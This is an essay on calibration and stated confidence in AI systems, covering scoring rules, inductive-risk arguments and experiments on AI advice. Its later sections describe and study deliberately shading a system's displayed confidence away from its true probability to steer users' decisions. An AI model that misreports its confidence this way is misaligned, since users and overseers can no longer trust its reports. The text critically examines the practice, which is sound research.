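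### Checking the number against outcomes

Anyone with the hospital's records can check whether a system's probabilities are calibrated. A score that blends probability with stakes fails that check by design. If a hundred patients with a 10% risk of infection each get a score of 0.68, and ten become infected, the system looks grossly overconfident. An auditor can't tell whether the designer raised the scores to reflect the danger or the system overestimated the risk.

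Some common tests would miss the change. AUROC, for example, measures how often a system scores a case that turns out positive above one that turns out negative. Multiplying everyone's odds by 19 leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, make this point about language-model agents that estimate, at each step of a task, how likely they are to succeed. In their experiments on four benchmarks, recalibrating these estimates could substantially change a score that rewards accurate probabilities while leaving measures of ranking almost unchanged. This matters in practice because a rule such as "hand over to a person when the chance of success drops below 60%" depends on the probability itself.

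If the weight varies with the danger, the scores don't even rank patients by probability. A patient with a 50% chance of a milder infection, for which w is 2, gets a score of 0.67, slightly below the 0.68 of the burned patient, whose infection is only a fifth as likely.

Defenders of a number that combines probability with stakes could propose testing it by its results, as MYCIN's evaluators did when they asked specialists to rate its prescriptions. This is a fair test of the advice but shows less about the number. Bad patient outcomes could come from a wrong probability or from a wrong weight on the stakes, and these need different fixes. Even good outcomes would support the number only for patients with the stakes the designer assumed.

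### How a scoring rule can reward the true belief

Since a calibrated system may still fail to tell patients apart, forecasters also use scoring rules, which grade each forecast against what happened. The best known, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the reported probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p. The expected score from reporting q is

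p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The report affects only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe. For the burned patient, reporting the believed probability of 0.1 gives an expected score of 0.09. Reporting 0.68 adds 0.58², for a total of about 0.43.

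Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, but some natural-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between the reported probability q and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), a forecaster who believed the probability was 10% would expect a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8q, and would do best by reporting zero.

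### One probability for every threshold

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) connects scoring rules, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome, to decisions like a doctor's. Suppose a user acts when the reported probability is above a threshold c. If the two possible losses are scaled to add up to 1, the loss from acting needlessly is c and the loss from failing to act when needed is 1 − c. For the typical burned patient, these losses are 0.05 and 0.95.

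This user's loss is a crude scoring rule. It is proper because the true probability always puts the user on the right side of the threshold, but it is not strictly proper because any other number on that side does just as well. Schervish showed that, apart from some irregular cases, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of such losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the weight is positive almost everywhere, the rule is strictly proper.

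The Brier score gives every threshold c a weight of 2. If the claim is true, users with thresholds above the report q lose, and integrating their weighted loss, 2(1 − c), from q to 1 gives the Brier penalty (1 − q)². If the claim is false, users with thresholds below q lose, and integrating 2c from 0 to q gives the Brier penalty q².

The same sum shows which users a blended score harms. If the system reports 0.68 when the probability is 10%, users with thresholds below 10% still act, and those with thresholds above 68% still wait. A user with a threshold c between the two acts when they should have waited, and loses c − 0.1 on average. Adding up 2(c − 0.1) from 0.1 to 0.68 gives 0.58², the amount that the false report added to the Brier score. The typical patient, with a threshold of 5%, loses nothing, but the drug-sensitive patient, with a threshold of 24%, loses 0.14 on this scale, which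 is the 3.5 units calculated earlier.

Other proper scoring rules suit other mixtures of users. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) explains that the logarithmic score, whose penalty is −log q when the claim is true, gives most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. This roughly suits decisions about fire insurance, where people should choose very differently if the chance of the house burning down is 1% rather than 0.01%. For rain, the middle thresholds matter more, since few people plan a picnic differently at 3% and 5%. In 2021 ECMWF asked participants in a live event for their thresholds for decisions such as going to the beach or leaving a campsite in strong winds. A score weighted by their answers was higher than the ordinary Brier score because the participants had little interest in high thresholds.

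Reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss at every decision threshold, so the forecaster doesn't need to know who the users are. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated a system that decides whether to send an answer for human review. When they combined two reports with an ill-suited formula, decisions were just as good at a threshold of 50%, but at 20% the avoidable loss rose from 0.165 to 0.182. Testing a system at one threshold can therefore miss errors that hurt users who have a different one.

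Real systems don't know the true probability, which weakens the claim that reporting probability alone serves every user. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme et al., 2023) compares users who follow a series of forecasts with users who are told only the long-run average. It proves that optimising for a single scoring rule, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee that every user who follows the forecasts does about as well as those told only the average. Calibrated forecasts do guarantee this in the long run, whatever the users' utilities. A designer who wants to serve unknown users should therefore check calibration as well as the score.

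### Combining evidence

Doctors rarely rely on a single source, and the likelihood ratios of independent findings multiply. Suppose 10% of burned patients have the infection, and either of two independent tests alone would lower a patient's chance to 4%. To combine the two reports, Tammet and colleagues multiply the odds from each and divide by the base-rate odds, since both reports already include the base rate. Multiplying 1/24 by 1/24 and dividing by 1/9 gives odds of 1/64, a probability of about 1.5%.

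Now suppose each test's software reports a blended score with w set to 19. The 4% becomes 0.44. A doctor who combines the two scores with the 10% base rate in the same way gets 85%. The two reassuring tests now strongly favor treatment because the calculation counts the weight twice.

In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Horvitz and Heckerman found that INTERNIST-1, an early program for diagnosis in internal medicine, combined numbers in a way that did not fit their meaning, as MYCIN had. INTERNIST-1 added up its experts' ratings, from 0 to 5, of how strongly a finding should make a doctor consider a disease.

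The blended score has a mathematical defence. *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning* (Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, 1986) presents a proof by the physicist Richard Cox that any measure of belief with a few intuitive properties must be a probability or an order-preserving (monotonic) rescaling of one. With a fixed weight, the blended score is such a rescaling.

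But blended scores need their own rules because they don't follow those of probability. The probabilities of infection and no infection add up to 100%, but the blended scores for 10% and 90% are 0.68 and 0.99, which add up to 1.67. The designer also wants to give dangerous organisms more weight than mild ones, so no single formula can convert between scores and probabilities. The designer could avoid errors inside the system by combining the evidence as probabilities and applying the weight at the end, but the error would return when a doctor combined the result with a score from another system that had done the same.

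### Users who have no utilities to apply

Schervish's result helps only people who can set a threshold. Levinstein notes that it assumes a definite utility function, and leaves open what happens without one. A doctor without a threshold may default to 50% and decide not to treat a patient with a 10% risk. The blended score would then prompt treatment, which on average would reduce harm by 1 unit for the typical patient but increase it by 3.5 units for the drug-sensitive patient. If every doctor used a 50% threshold and every patient had a 10% risk, blending would do less harm overall than reporting probability alone as long as more than 78% of patients were typical.

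This is a serious argument for blending, and experiments would be needed to show whether people act better on a shaded number. However, users can often apply a probability without explicit utilities. At 10%, there are nine uninfected patients for every infected one, so treatment is worthwhile if missing an infection is more than nine times as bad as treating needlessly. Many doctors could judge this without putting a number on either harm. The ratio of harms is 19 for the typical patient, so treatment is worthwhile, but only about 3 for the drug-sensitive one, so it is not.

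Decision analysts don't think numbers are enough. Henrion and colleagues write that an analyst who merely presents expected utilities and tells the client to choose the highest is unlikely to be effective, because people need to understand why one choice is better. A bare "10%" has the same weakness, but an AI system can remedy it by explaining the stakes without changing the probability.

### Systems built for one decision

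Suppose a hospital uses a program solely to select burned patients for treatment, and the stakes are typical for every patient. It then matters only whether the program's internal value is above the 5% threshold, so values of 0.10 and 0.68 are equally good. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) represents such an application by putting all of a scoring rule's weight on one threshold. The Brier score would also reward accuracy at thresholds the hospital never uses, so the program's designers might prefer to train it directly on how serious each kind of error is.

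A general-purpose score can even rate a wrong answer above a correct one. The Brier score, for example, adds the squared errors for every class, and lower scores are better. With three classes, a forecast of 34%, 33% and 33% scores 0.653 when the first class is the true one. A forecast of 51%, 49% and 0% scores 0.520 when the second class is the true one, even though the system has chosen wrongly. This ranking is perverse if only the choice matters. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) proposes adding a penalty for wrong choices. With three classes, any penalty above one-sixth ensures that every correct choice scores better than every wrong one. If ties are broken in a fixed way, the rule remains strictly proper, so the designer can reward correct choices without giving the system a reason to distort its probabilities.

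Stakes change, and a full probability remains useful when they do. If a new drug halved the harm of needless treatment, for example, the hospital's threshold would fall from 5% to about 2.6%. With calibrated probabilities that tell patients apart, the staff would only need to change the cut-off. A program trained only to sort patients at 5% might never have learned to distinguish a 2% risk from a 4% one, in which case they would have to retrain it. If the stakes never changed and nobody read the number, there would be little reason to insist on a full probability.

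## Whether any report of confidence can be free of stakes

Designers who want a system to report probability alone assume that someone can state a probability without first judging how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers of science have debated this assumption since the 1950s, focusing on the argument from inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. If the argument holds for probabilities as well as for unqualified statements, designers cannot keep the stakes entirely out of stated confidence.

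### Rudner's argument

The best-known version comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Others had already pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study partly on moral grounds. Rudner thought this too weak, because critics could reply that the choice comes before the research and is no part of scientific method. He looked for a value judgment inside the method, and argued from three premises:

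1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how serious a mistake would be.

If all three are true, scientists make value judgments as part of their job. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Suppose that wrongly accepting the drug does 999 units of harm and wrongly rejecting it does 1. The manufacturer should then accept it only if the chance that it is toxic is below 0.1%. If wrongly accepting the buckles does 4 units of harm and wrongly rejecting them does 1, the manufacturer should accept them if the chance that they are defective is below 20%.

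The second premise is hard to dispute, but Isaac Levi challenged the third in 1960. He argued that deciding what to believe is different from deciding what to do, and that a researcher who only wants the truth can set a standard of evidence without considering practical consequences. An AI system could similarly answer without hedging whenever it is at least 95% sure. But users will act on its answers, and an error rate that is harmless in film trivia could kill someone if the question is about a drug dose. Designers who adopt the rule accept those harms, whether or not they have thought about them.

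### Jeffrey's reply

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejects the first premise. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. Suppose the evidence makes this 98% likely. A doctor might require 99.9% before injecting children, while a vet might require only 95% before injecting pet monkeys. A laboratory that accepts the hypothesis misleads the doctor, and one that rejects it misleads the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would still give the vet the wrong answer.

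Jeffrey concludes that the laboratory should either report the probability and let each user decide, or make a separate decision for each use. The second option is hopeless for a scientific law, since people rely on the same law in countless decisions where errors have different consequences. Much the same is true of a general-purpose AI system.

Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and would be hard to put into practice even with one. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them. The view is hard to apply to language models too, because a thirty-sentence answer with a percentage after every claim would be almost unreadable. Designers therefore have to let a system assert some claims without a percentage, and Rudner's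 argument still applies to those claims.

### Whether stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who determines that the probability is p thereby accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires judging that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypothesis, including this one, but he considered the objection among the strongest against his view.

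Jeffrey's answer works for having a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* distinguishes outright belief, as in "I think I switched off the gas", from credence, as in "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas". Someone can be 70% sure without also having a belief about the 70% figure. Likewise, a program can compute a 10% chance of infection without first deciding whether there is enough evidence for that figure. If it had to decide that first, it would also have to decide whether there was enough evidence for that decision, and so on without end.

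Before a doctor sees the figure, though, someone must decide that it is reliable enough. Suppose developers test the program on 100 patients to whom it gave a 10% chance of infection, and ten turn out to be infected. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5.5% to 17%. The typical burned patient has a treatment threshold of 5%, so the whole range favours treatment. But the patient who has reacted badly to antibiotics has a threshold of 14%, which is inside the range, so the developers have a reason to collect more data. If they find 100 infections among 1,000 such patients, the interval narrows to about 8–12%, and waiting is the better choice for this patient. Whether 100 test patients are enough therefore depends on the decisions doctors will use the figure to make.

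Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, has responded to the suggestion that scientists should simply be clear about their uncertainty. She argues that someone must still decide whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that the judgment "that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment" (quoted in Betz 2013, *In defence of the value free ideal*).

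This is a good argument against the idea that a probability can reach users without anyone making a value judgment, but it doesn't support a blended score. The danger of missing an infection is a reason to test the program on 900 more patients, but it doesn't justify printing 15% when the evidence supports 10%. Douglas similarly argues that values may help settle how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence.

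In *Inductive risk* (2022), Dressel asks whether even an ideal scientist would have to make such judgments. Dressel imagines a scientist who is deciding whether to use a model and gives a weight of T to the consequences for science and 1 − T to those for everyone else. Suppose that a good model benefits science as much as a bad one harms it. If T is 1, the scientist should use the model when it is more than 50% likely to give true results. Suppose also that a bad model harms patients 19 times as much as a good one helps them. If T is 0, the threshold is 95%. If T is 0.5, and a good model is worth as much to science as to patients, the threshold is 91%.

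The scientist is not logically required to set T below 1, so Dressel concludes that an ideal scientist can ignore outside consequences, but sometimes should not. Similarly, a company could release a diagnostic program as soon as its accuracy was good enough for a journal article, but patients would have good reason to object.

The company could also leave some of this judgment to users. *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill, 2019) develops a model that represents how confident people are in their probability judgments and keeps beliefs separate from values in decisions. Similarly, the program could report that the infection rate is between 5.5% and 17% with 95% confidence, and between about 3% and 27% with 99.99% confidence. A doctor making a higher-stakes decision could then use the wider range, and the developers wouldn't have to guess which one the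 doctor needs.

### An 8% chance in words

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), Steele revives Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form in which advisers must report their beliefs. An adviser's belief may be more precise than the reporting scale allows, and the adviser must then choose which way to distort it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses such a scale. In its guidance to authors, which Hill quotes, "unlikely" means a probability of 0–33% and "very unlikely" means 0–10%. An estimate of 8% fits both phrases, so the estimate alone does not determine which one to use.

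Suppose a hospital program uses this scale to report an 8% chance of infection for each of two patients, and doctors take each phrase to mean the middle of its range. (Real readers' interpretations vary much more.) A missed infection would do either patient 15 units of harm. A needless course of antibiotics would do 1 unit of harm to patient A and 2 to patient B, so the thresholds for treating them are about 6% and 12%. At 8%, the doctor should treat A and not B.

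| Program's report | Doctor's reading | Patient A (threshold 6%) | Patient B (threshold 12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" | 5% | Waits, 0.28 units worse off | Waits, correctly |
| "Unlikely" | About 17% | Treated, correctly | Treated, 0.64 units worse off |
| "8%" | 8% | Treated, correctly | Waits, correctly |

Neither phrase serves both patients. If more than about 70% of patients are like A, "unlikely" does less harm overall, and otherwise "very unlikely" does. Whoever picks the phrase has to weigh harm to one group against harm to the other. The hospital could require the narrowest phrase that fits, so that the program doesn't have to choose for each patient. But that rule favours B over A, even if the people who wrote it never thought about either.

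The 8% figure avoids the conflict in this example. It may be rounded from 8.3%, but rounding to the nearest whole percentage point changes a probability by at most half a point. When the two possible losses add up to 20 units, this adds at most 0.1 units to a user's average loss. If they add up to 20,000, it could add 100 units, and the system should show a decimal place if its evidence supports one. The IPCC guidance also recommends numerical ranges over phrases when there is enough information. Steele's argument is therefore strongest when an interface allows only words, coloured bands or a warning light, because a system that can state a number can make the distortion very small.

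Steele also uses the difference between private and public decisions to complete Rudner's reply about accepting probabilities. A doctor can act on a private hunch without ever putting it on record, but an adviser has to give other people something definite to rely on and is responsible for choosing a form they can use.

### Betz's hedged claims

Betz thinks scientific advisers can avoid Rudner's argument by making weaker claims. The argument works, in Betz's view, only if advisers must give plain answers such as "dioxins cause cancer" when the evidence is uncertain. They can instead say that the evidence is consistent with a danger, give a range, or state what follows if one accepts a certain error rate. They can weaken a claim until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic". Such claims could in principle be false, but no one weighs the moral consequences of error before relying on them.

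The IPCC guidance is Betz's main example. It distinguishes six levels of understanding and suggests a kind of statement for each. At the lowest level, scientists say that a process is poorly understood. At higher levels, they might give the direction of a change, its order of magnitude or a range. At the highest level, they might give a full probability distribution. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't require scientists to express all uncertainty as probability. An AI system without enough evidence for "8%" could say so.

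Safer claims are often less useful. The range of 3–27% for the burned patients is secure, but it includes both the 5% and the 14% thresholds, so the doctor can't use it to decide how to treat either patient. "Between 0% and 100%" would be safer still. Choosing how far to hedge therefore means trading off error against usefulness. Betz's comparison with "plutonium is toxic" sets one standard of certainty for all claims, so advisers can't adjust the hedge to suit the policy they prefer. But when data are scarce, users may learn very little from a claim that meets this standard.

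Some claims are both safe and informative. "Of 100 patients whom the program rated at 10%, ten were infected" is a matter of record and shows the doctor both the rate and the amount of evidence behind it. A system can report this along with its best estimate. Betz acknowledges the objection that careful, value-free advice might lead to worse decisions or that policymakers might ignore it, but finds no detailed empirical evidence and calls for more research.

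Advisers who report accurate probabilities would still influence the decision. A talk at the Australasian Association of Philosophy conference (AAP 2026) argued that scientists who advise governments also help choose which policies, possible states of the world and outcomes to consider. For the burned patient, a program might give the correct probability of infection but never mention that the doctor could order a test. The doctor would then choose between treating and waiting when testing first would have been best.

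### The bank cases

Rudner's argument is about what people accept and report. Some philosophers hold that stakes can also affect whether a person knows something. They call this view pragmatic encroachment, and its standard examples involve a bank.

In a 1992 paper, Keith DeRose imagined driving to a bank with his wife on a Friday afternoon to deposit their pay. The queues are long, so he suggests coming back on Saturday. He says he knows the bank will be open because he was there on a Saturday two weeks earlier. In a second version, the couple have written a large cheque that will bounce unless they deposit the money before Monday. His wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours and asks whether he really knows. He says no, and goes in to check. Both answers seem right, even though his evidence is the same in both versions.

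DeRose's own explanation is that the standard for using the word "know" is higher in the second conversation. Jason Stanley used similar cases in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) to argue that the stakes affect knowledge itself. In one of Stanley's versions, the customers have an urgent bill to pay but are unaware of it. Nothing in their conversation has raised the standard for using the word, but Stanley holds that they do not know the bank will be open, because so much depends on it.

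It is easy to slide from this view about knowledge to a view about stated confidence, but there are three separate claims here.

If Stanley is right that stakes affect knowledge, two people could read the same correct answer from an AI system, and only the one with less to lose would know it. That would be a reason for the system to avoid telling users that they "can be certain" when it doesn't know what they will do with the answer. It would not change a report of "95%", since someone who gives a probability is not claiming to know that the answer is correct.

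**Stakes affect when a flat assertion is proper.** This follows from Stanley's view if people should assert only what they know. Rudner's third premise supports the same conclusion without Stanley's view, since "The bank is open tomorrow" may be good enough for a casual visitor but careless advice to someone whose cheque will bounce if the bank is closed. A system that can state a number should give the 95% and suggest checking the opening hours.

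The claim that stakes affect degrees of belief is the only one that would justify changing the number itself. The main argument for it starts from the idea that a degree of belief is a readiness to act. A man who is 95% sure that the bank will be open should accept a bet that wins him $1 if it is open and loses him $10 if it is closed. He would probably refuse to risk his house at the same odds. If his readiness to bet measures his belief, his belief seems to weaken as the stakes rise.

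The main argument against the claim is that the stakes explain the difference in behaviour without any difference in confidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the bank will be closed on Saturday, and queuing on Friday means a loss of 1 unit. If missing the deposit means a loss of 2 units, waiting until Saturday has an expected loss of 0.1, so the couple should go home. If it means a loss of 100 units, the expected loss is 5, and they should queue. In both cases they are 95% sure that the bank will be open. The refusal to bet a house has a similar explanation. Jeffrey points out that a $1,000 bet differs from a $1 bet at the same odds because the value of money to a person doesn't rise in proportion to the amount. He concludes that betting odds are a reliable sign of belief only within a certain range of stakes, much as a mercury thermometer is reliable only within a certain range of temperatures.

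A supporter of encroachment could reply with Timothy Williamson's theory that a person's evidence is what that person knows. If high stakes reduce what the customers know, they also reduce the customers' evidence, which could lower the probability they should give. But if the bank opens on 95 of 100 such Saturdays, customers who say "80%" whenever they have a large bill to pay will be badly calibrated. They would be well calibrated if they said "95%" and queued anyway. The theory also implies that a customer with a large cheque to cover needs two probabilities for the same event if a neighbour asks about a trivial errand to the same bank. Like a blended score, either number would mislead users with different stakes.

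### Choices made before the first probability

Even if stakes should not change a probability, they can influence how developers build the system that produces it. Karaca's *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (2021) examines binary classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, such as patients with and without heart disease. Developers building a classifier have to minimise inductive risk, the risk of error, in its intended uses. Karaca argues that the data alone don't determine how to do this, so developers must make social value judgments about how bad each kind of error would be.

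Stakes most directly affect a classifier that outputs only "yes" or "no", because its developers have to choose a cutoff. If they instead use a strictly proper scoring rule to train it to output probabilities, users can choose the cutoff. But the developers still have to choose which rule to use, and when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, that choice affects the thresholds at which it will be most accurate.

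Developers also make choices earlier in the design process. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that developers of programs that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes face trade-offs that reflect values throughout the design. They must decide, for example, whether "reoffending" means committing a crime, being arrested or being convicted. Police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime, and they watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so a program can predict arrests accurately and still give a misleading picture of crime.

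Douglas found similar choices in research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Researchers had to decide whether borderline tissue samples were cancerous, what level of statistical significance to require, and whether to use a model in which low doses are harmless. Researchers who worried most about public health had reason to count the borderline samples as cancerous.

The burn program could raise the same problem. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 burned patients, and doctors took cultures from 600 of them. Eighty of those 600 clearly had the infection, and another 40 had borderline results. The developers must decide where to set the cutoff for a positive culture, and whether to include the 400 untested patients as uninfected.

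| Patients included | Borderline results count as uninfected | Borderline results count as infected |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 8% | 12% |
| The 600 with cultures | 13% | 20% |

These are the average probabilities that a calibrated program would report in each case. A doctor with a 10% threshold who relied on the average would treat in three of the four cases. Checking each version of the program against its own records would not reveal the difference, because each matches the labels its developers gave it. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free* that values also enter through design choices inside the algorithm, and that anyone who examines only the data and the final decisions will therefore miss them.

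These examples do not show that every probability is a blended score. Dressel observes that values can help define a question without affecting the estimate that answers it. "What is the chance of a clearly positive culture?" and "What is the chance of at least a borderline culture?" are different questions, and 8% and 12% can both be correct answers. But the stakes affect the number if developers count borderline results as infections because missing an infection is dangerous, and the program then presents 12% simply as "the chance of infection". A system that states a number should therefore tell users exactly which event the number refers to and which patients the data came from.

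Developers can also replace some of these value judgments with evidence. Sterkenburg (2025) argues in *Values in machine learning* that some philosophers conclude too quickly from the limits of the data that algorithms must be value-laden, because developers often have good reasons for a design that concern only accuracy. But Sterkenburg accepts that putting those reasons into practice inevitably brings in other value judgments. Stamenkovic (2023) proposes in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’* that scientists minimise the influence of such values when they accept or reject claims, without expecting to eliminate it. For the burn program, the developers could follow up the 40 borderline patients. If 20 turned out to be infected and none of the untested patients did, the rate among all 1,000 would be 10%, regardless of how much anyone feared missing an infection.

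## Shading a stated confidence to improve the user's decision

Shading here means deliberately moving a stated confidence away from the probability to change what the user does. The strongest practical argument for it is that if people misuse accurate numbers in predictable ways, an inaccurate number could lead them to better decisions. For example, a doctor should treat a typical burn patient whose chance of infection is above 5%, but may read "10%" as "no". A designer who accepts that the evidence supports 10% could still want to show the doctor a higher number.

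Suppose a doctor treats only when the system shows a risk of at least 15%. If the system accurately shows 10%, the doctor waits, and the patient is 1 unit worse off on average. If the system triples its figures, the doctor sees 30% and treats. A second patient's true risk is 4%, which the system triples to 12%, so the doctor still correctly waits. The tripled figures lead this doctor to the right decision for both patients, while accurate figures do so only for the second.

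The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that the designer can predict how the user will respond to each number, since a doctor who treats at 10% would now needlessly treat the 4% patient. The second is that the designer knows the stakes, because a patient who tolerates the drug badly may be better off untreated at 10%. The third is that the user does not adapt to the shading.

Even the direction of people's errors is hard to predict. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reviews evidence that people sometimes treat probabilities near zero as no risk. But they tend to give low probabilities too much weight when they read a description of a single gamble, and too little after repeated experience. A new doctor reading "10%" and a colleague who has seen dozens of such patients recover might therefore need opposite corrections.

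### Experiments with altered confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether a model of users' behaviour could produce a more helpful stated confidence. Participants answered 32 two-choice questions in one of four tasks, such as dating a painting or recognising a US city in a photograph. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then change their response. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was about 80% accurate and roughly calibrated.

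People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would react to the advice, and another to predict how far the person would move. They then looked for the change in displayed confidence that gave the best final answers from these simulated users. If the advice favours an answer with probability p, the altered display shows a probability q, where

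log(q / (1 − q)) = α × log(p / (1 − p)) + β.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence shown to the user doesn't change. With both set to 1, 60% confidence is shown as 80%, and 90% as 96%. The researchers found a large value of β, so even weak advice appeared with substantial confidence.

They then recruited 50 new participants per task and randomly showed each person either the original or the altered confidence. The altered confidence improved final accuracy in nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated two tasks with people in the UK, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

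These gains depended on the advice being more accurate than the people who received it. For paintings, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people on their own, so anything that made people follow it more would probably have helped. Participants also got no feedback on individual questions and had little chance to notice the exaggeration. The researchers acknowledge that they treated users as static and say their methods are not yet suitable for practical use.

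Vodrahalli and colleagues altered confidence to correct for how people weigh advice, not for the stakes. They mention that a designer could choose α and β to reflect serious mistakes, but they didn't test this. Correcting for how people weigh advice can also move a number in the opposite direction from shading for the stakes. Their formula strengthens whichever answer is already more likely, so with α and β both set to 1, a 10% chance of *Pseudomonas* would appear as 4%. A doctor using the correct 5% threshold would then leave the patient untreated.

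A later experiment found a benefit from understating confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in pictures were a type that can indicate cancer, then practised with a program that was 94% accurate. One group saw the program's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. When the researchers later tested everyone without the program, only the first group had become better calibrated. Its calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. These participants had picked up a more cautious level of confidence, which suited people who were right only about 70% of the time, but they hadn't learned which cells were difficult.

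Exaggerating the confidence therefore improved people's answers when they could see the advice, while understating it improved their later judgment without the advice. A hospital may want both improvements, since its doctors need to use the program well and also cope when it is unavailable, but a single altered confidence figure is unlikely to produce both.

A confident tone can also discourage people from checking the reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI-written explanation of a moral judgment, in hedged, neutral or confident language. Confident language lowered the odds that a reader would report an error in the reasoning by about 40% compared with neutral language, but had no clear effect on agreement or trust. A company that tracked only users' agreement and trust would miss this harm.

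Adding doubt can help users if it is attached to the AI's wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 210 people to judge whether an AI had picked the puzzle piece that its human partner had described. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong choices. When the researchers added a precise description of each piece and a hedge to the wrong choices, people accepted only 36%. But the researchers could place those hedges accurately because they knew which choices were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty to place them, the hedges could do more harm than good. A system that could reliably identify its mistakes wouldn't need to shade its confidence, because it could truthfully report a low probability of being right.

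### Human-aligned calibration

Calibrated confidence can also lead to poor decisions because of how users combine it with their own judgment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a rational user becomes more willing to act when either the system's confidence or their own rises. They prove that in some situations no user who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even if the system is perfectly calibrated.

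For example, suppose a doctor has 400 burn patients. A needless course of antibiotics does 3 units of harm and a missed infection does 19, so treatment is worthwhile when the chance of infection is above about 14%. The system puts each patient's chance at 10% or 20%, and the doctor is either worried about the patient or not. Each cell of the table describes 100 patients.

| System's probability | Doctor not worried | Doctor worried |
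|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 infected | 19 infected |
| 20% | 28 infected | 12 infected |

The system is calibrated, since 20 of the 200 patients rated at 10% are infected, and 40 of the 200 rated at 20%. The doctor's worry is also slightly informative, with 31 infections among the patients the doctor is worried about and 29 among the others. But among the patients the doctor is worried about, those rated at 20% are less likely to be infected than those rated at 10%. This could happen if the doctor and the system both reacted to the same misleading sign, such as a fever caused by the burn itself.

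The best policy is to treat only the groups with 19 and 28 infections, for a total loss of 706 units. But a doctor who treats worrying patients at 10% will also treat them at 20%, and the best policy open to this doctor loses 742 units.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a system human-aligned if higher confidence from the user, the system or both never goes with a lower probability of the outcome. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the system separately for each level of the user's confidence. The system would ask whether the doctor was worried and then show 1%, 19%, 28% or 12%, and the doctor could apply the 14% threshold directly. These numbers are still probabilities, and they differ from the original ones because they use the doctor's judgment as evidence. The theorem therefore doesn't support raising a number because an infection is deadly.

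Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked their theory against 15,063 predictions from data that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected. People with advice did better than the advice alone only in the task about cities, where alignment was closest. But the four tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards players saw. When their first guess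 was not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher than players in the worst-aligned group.

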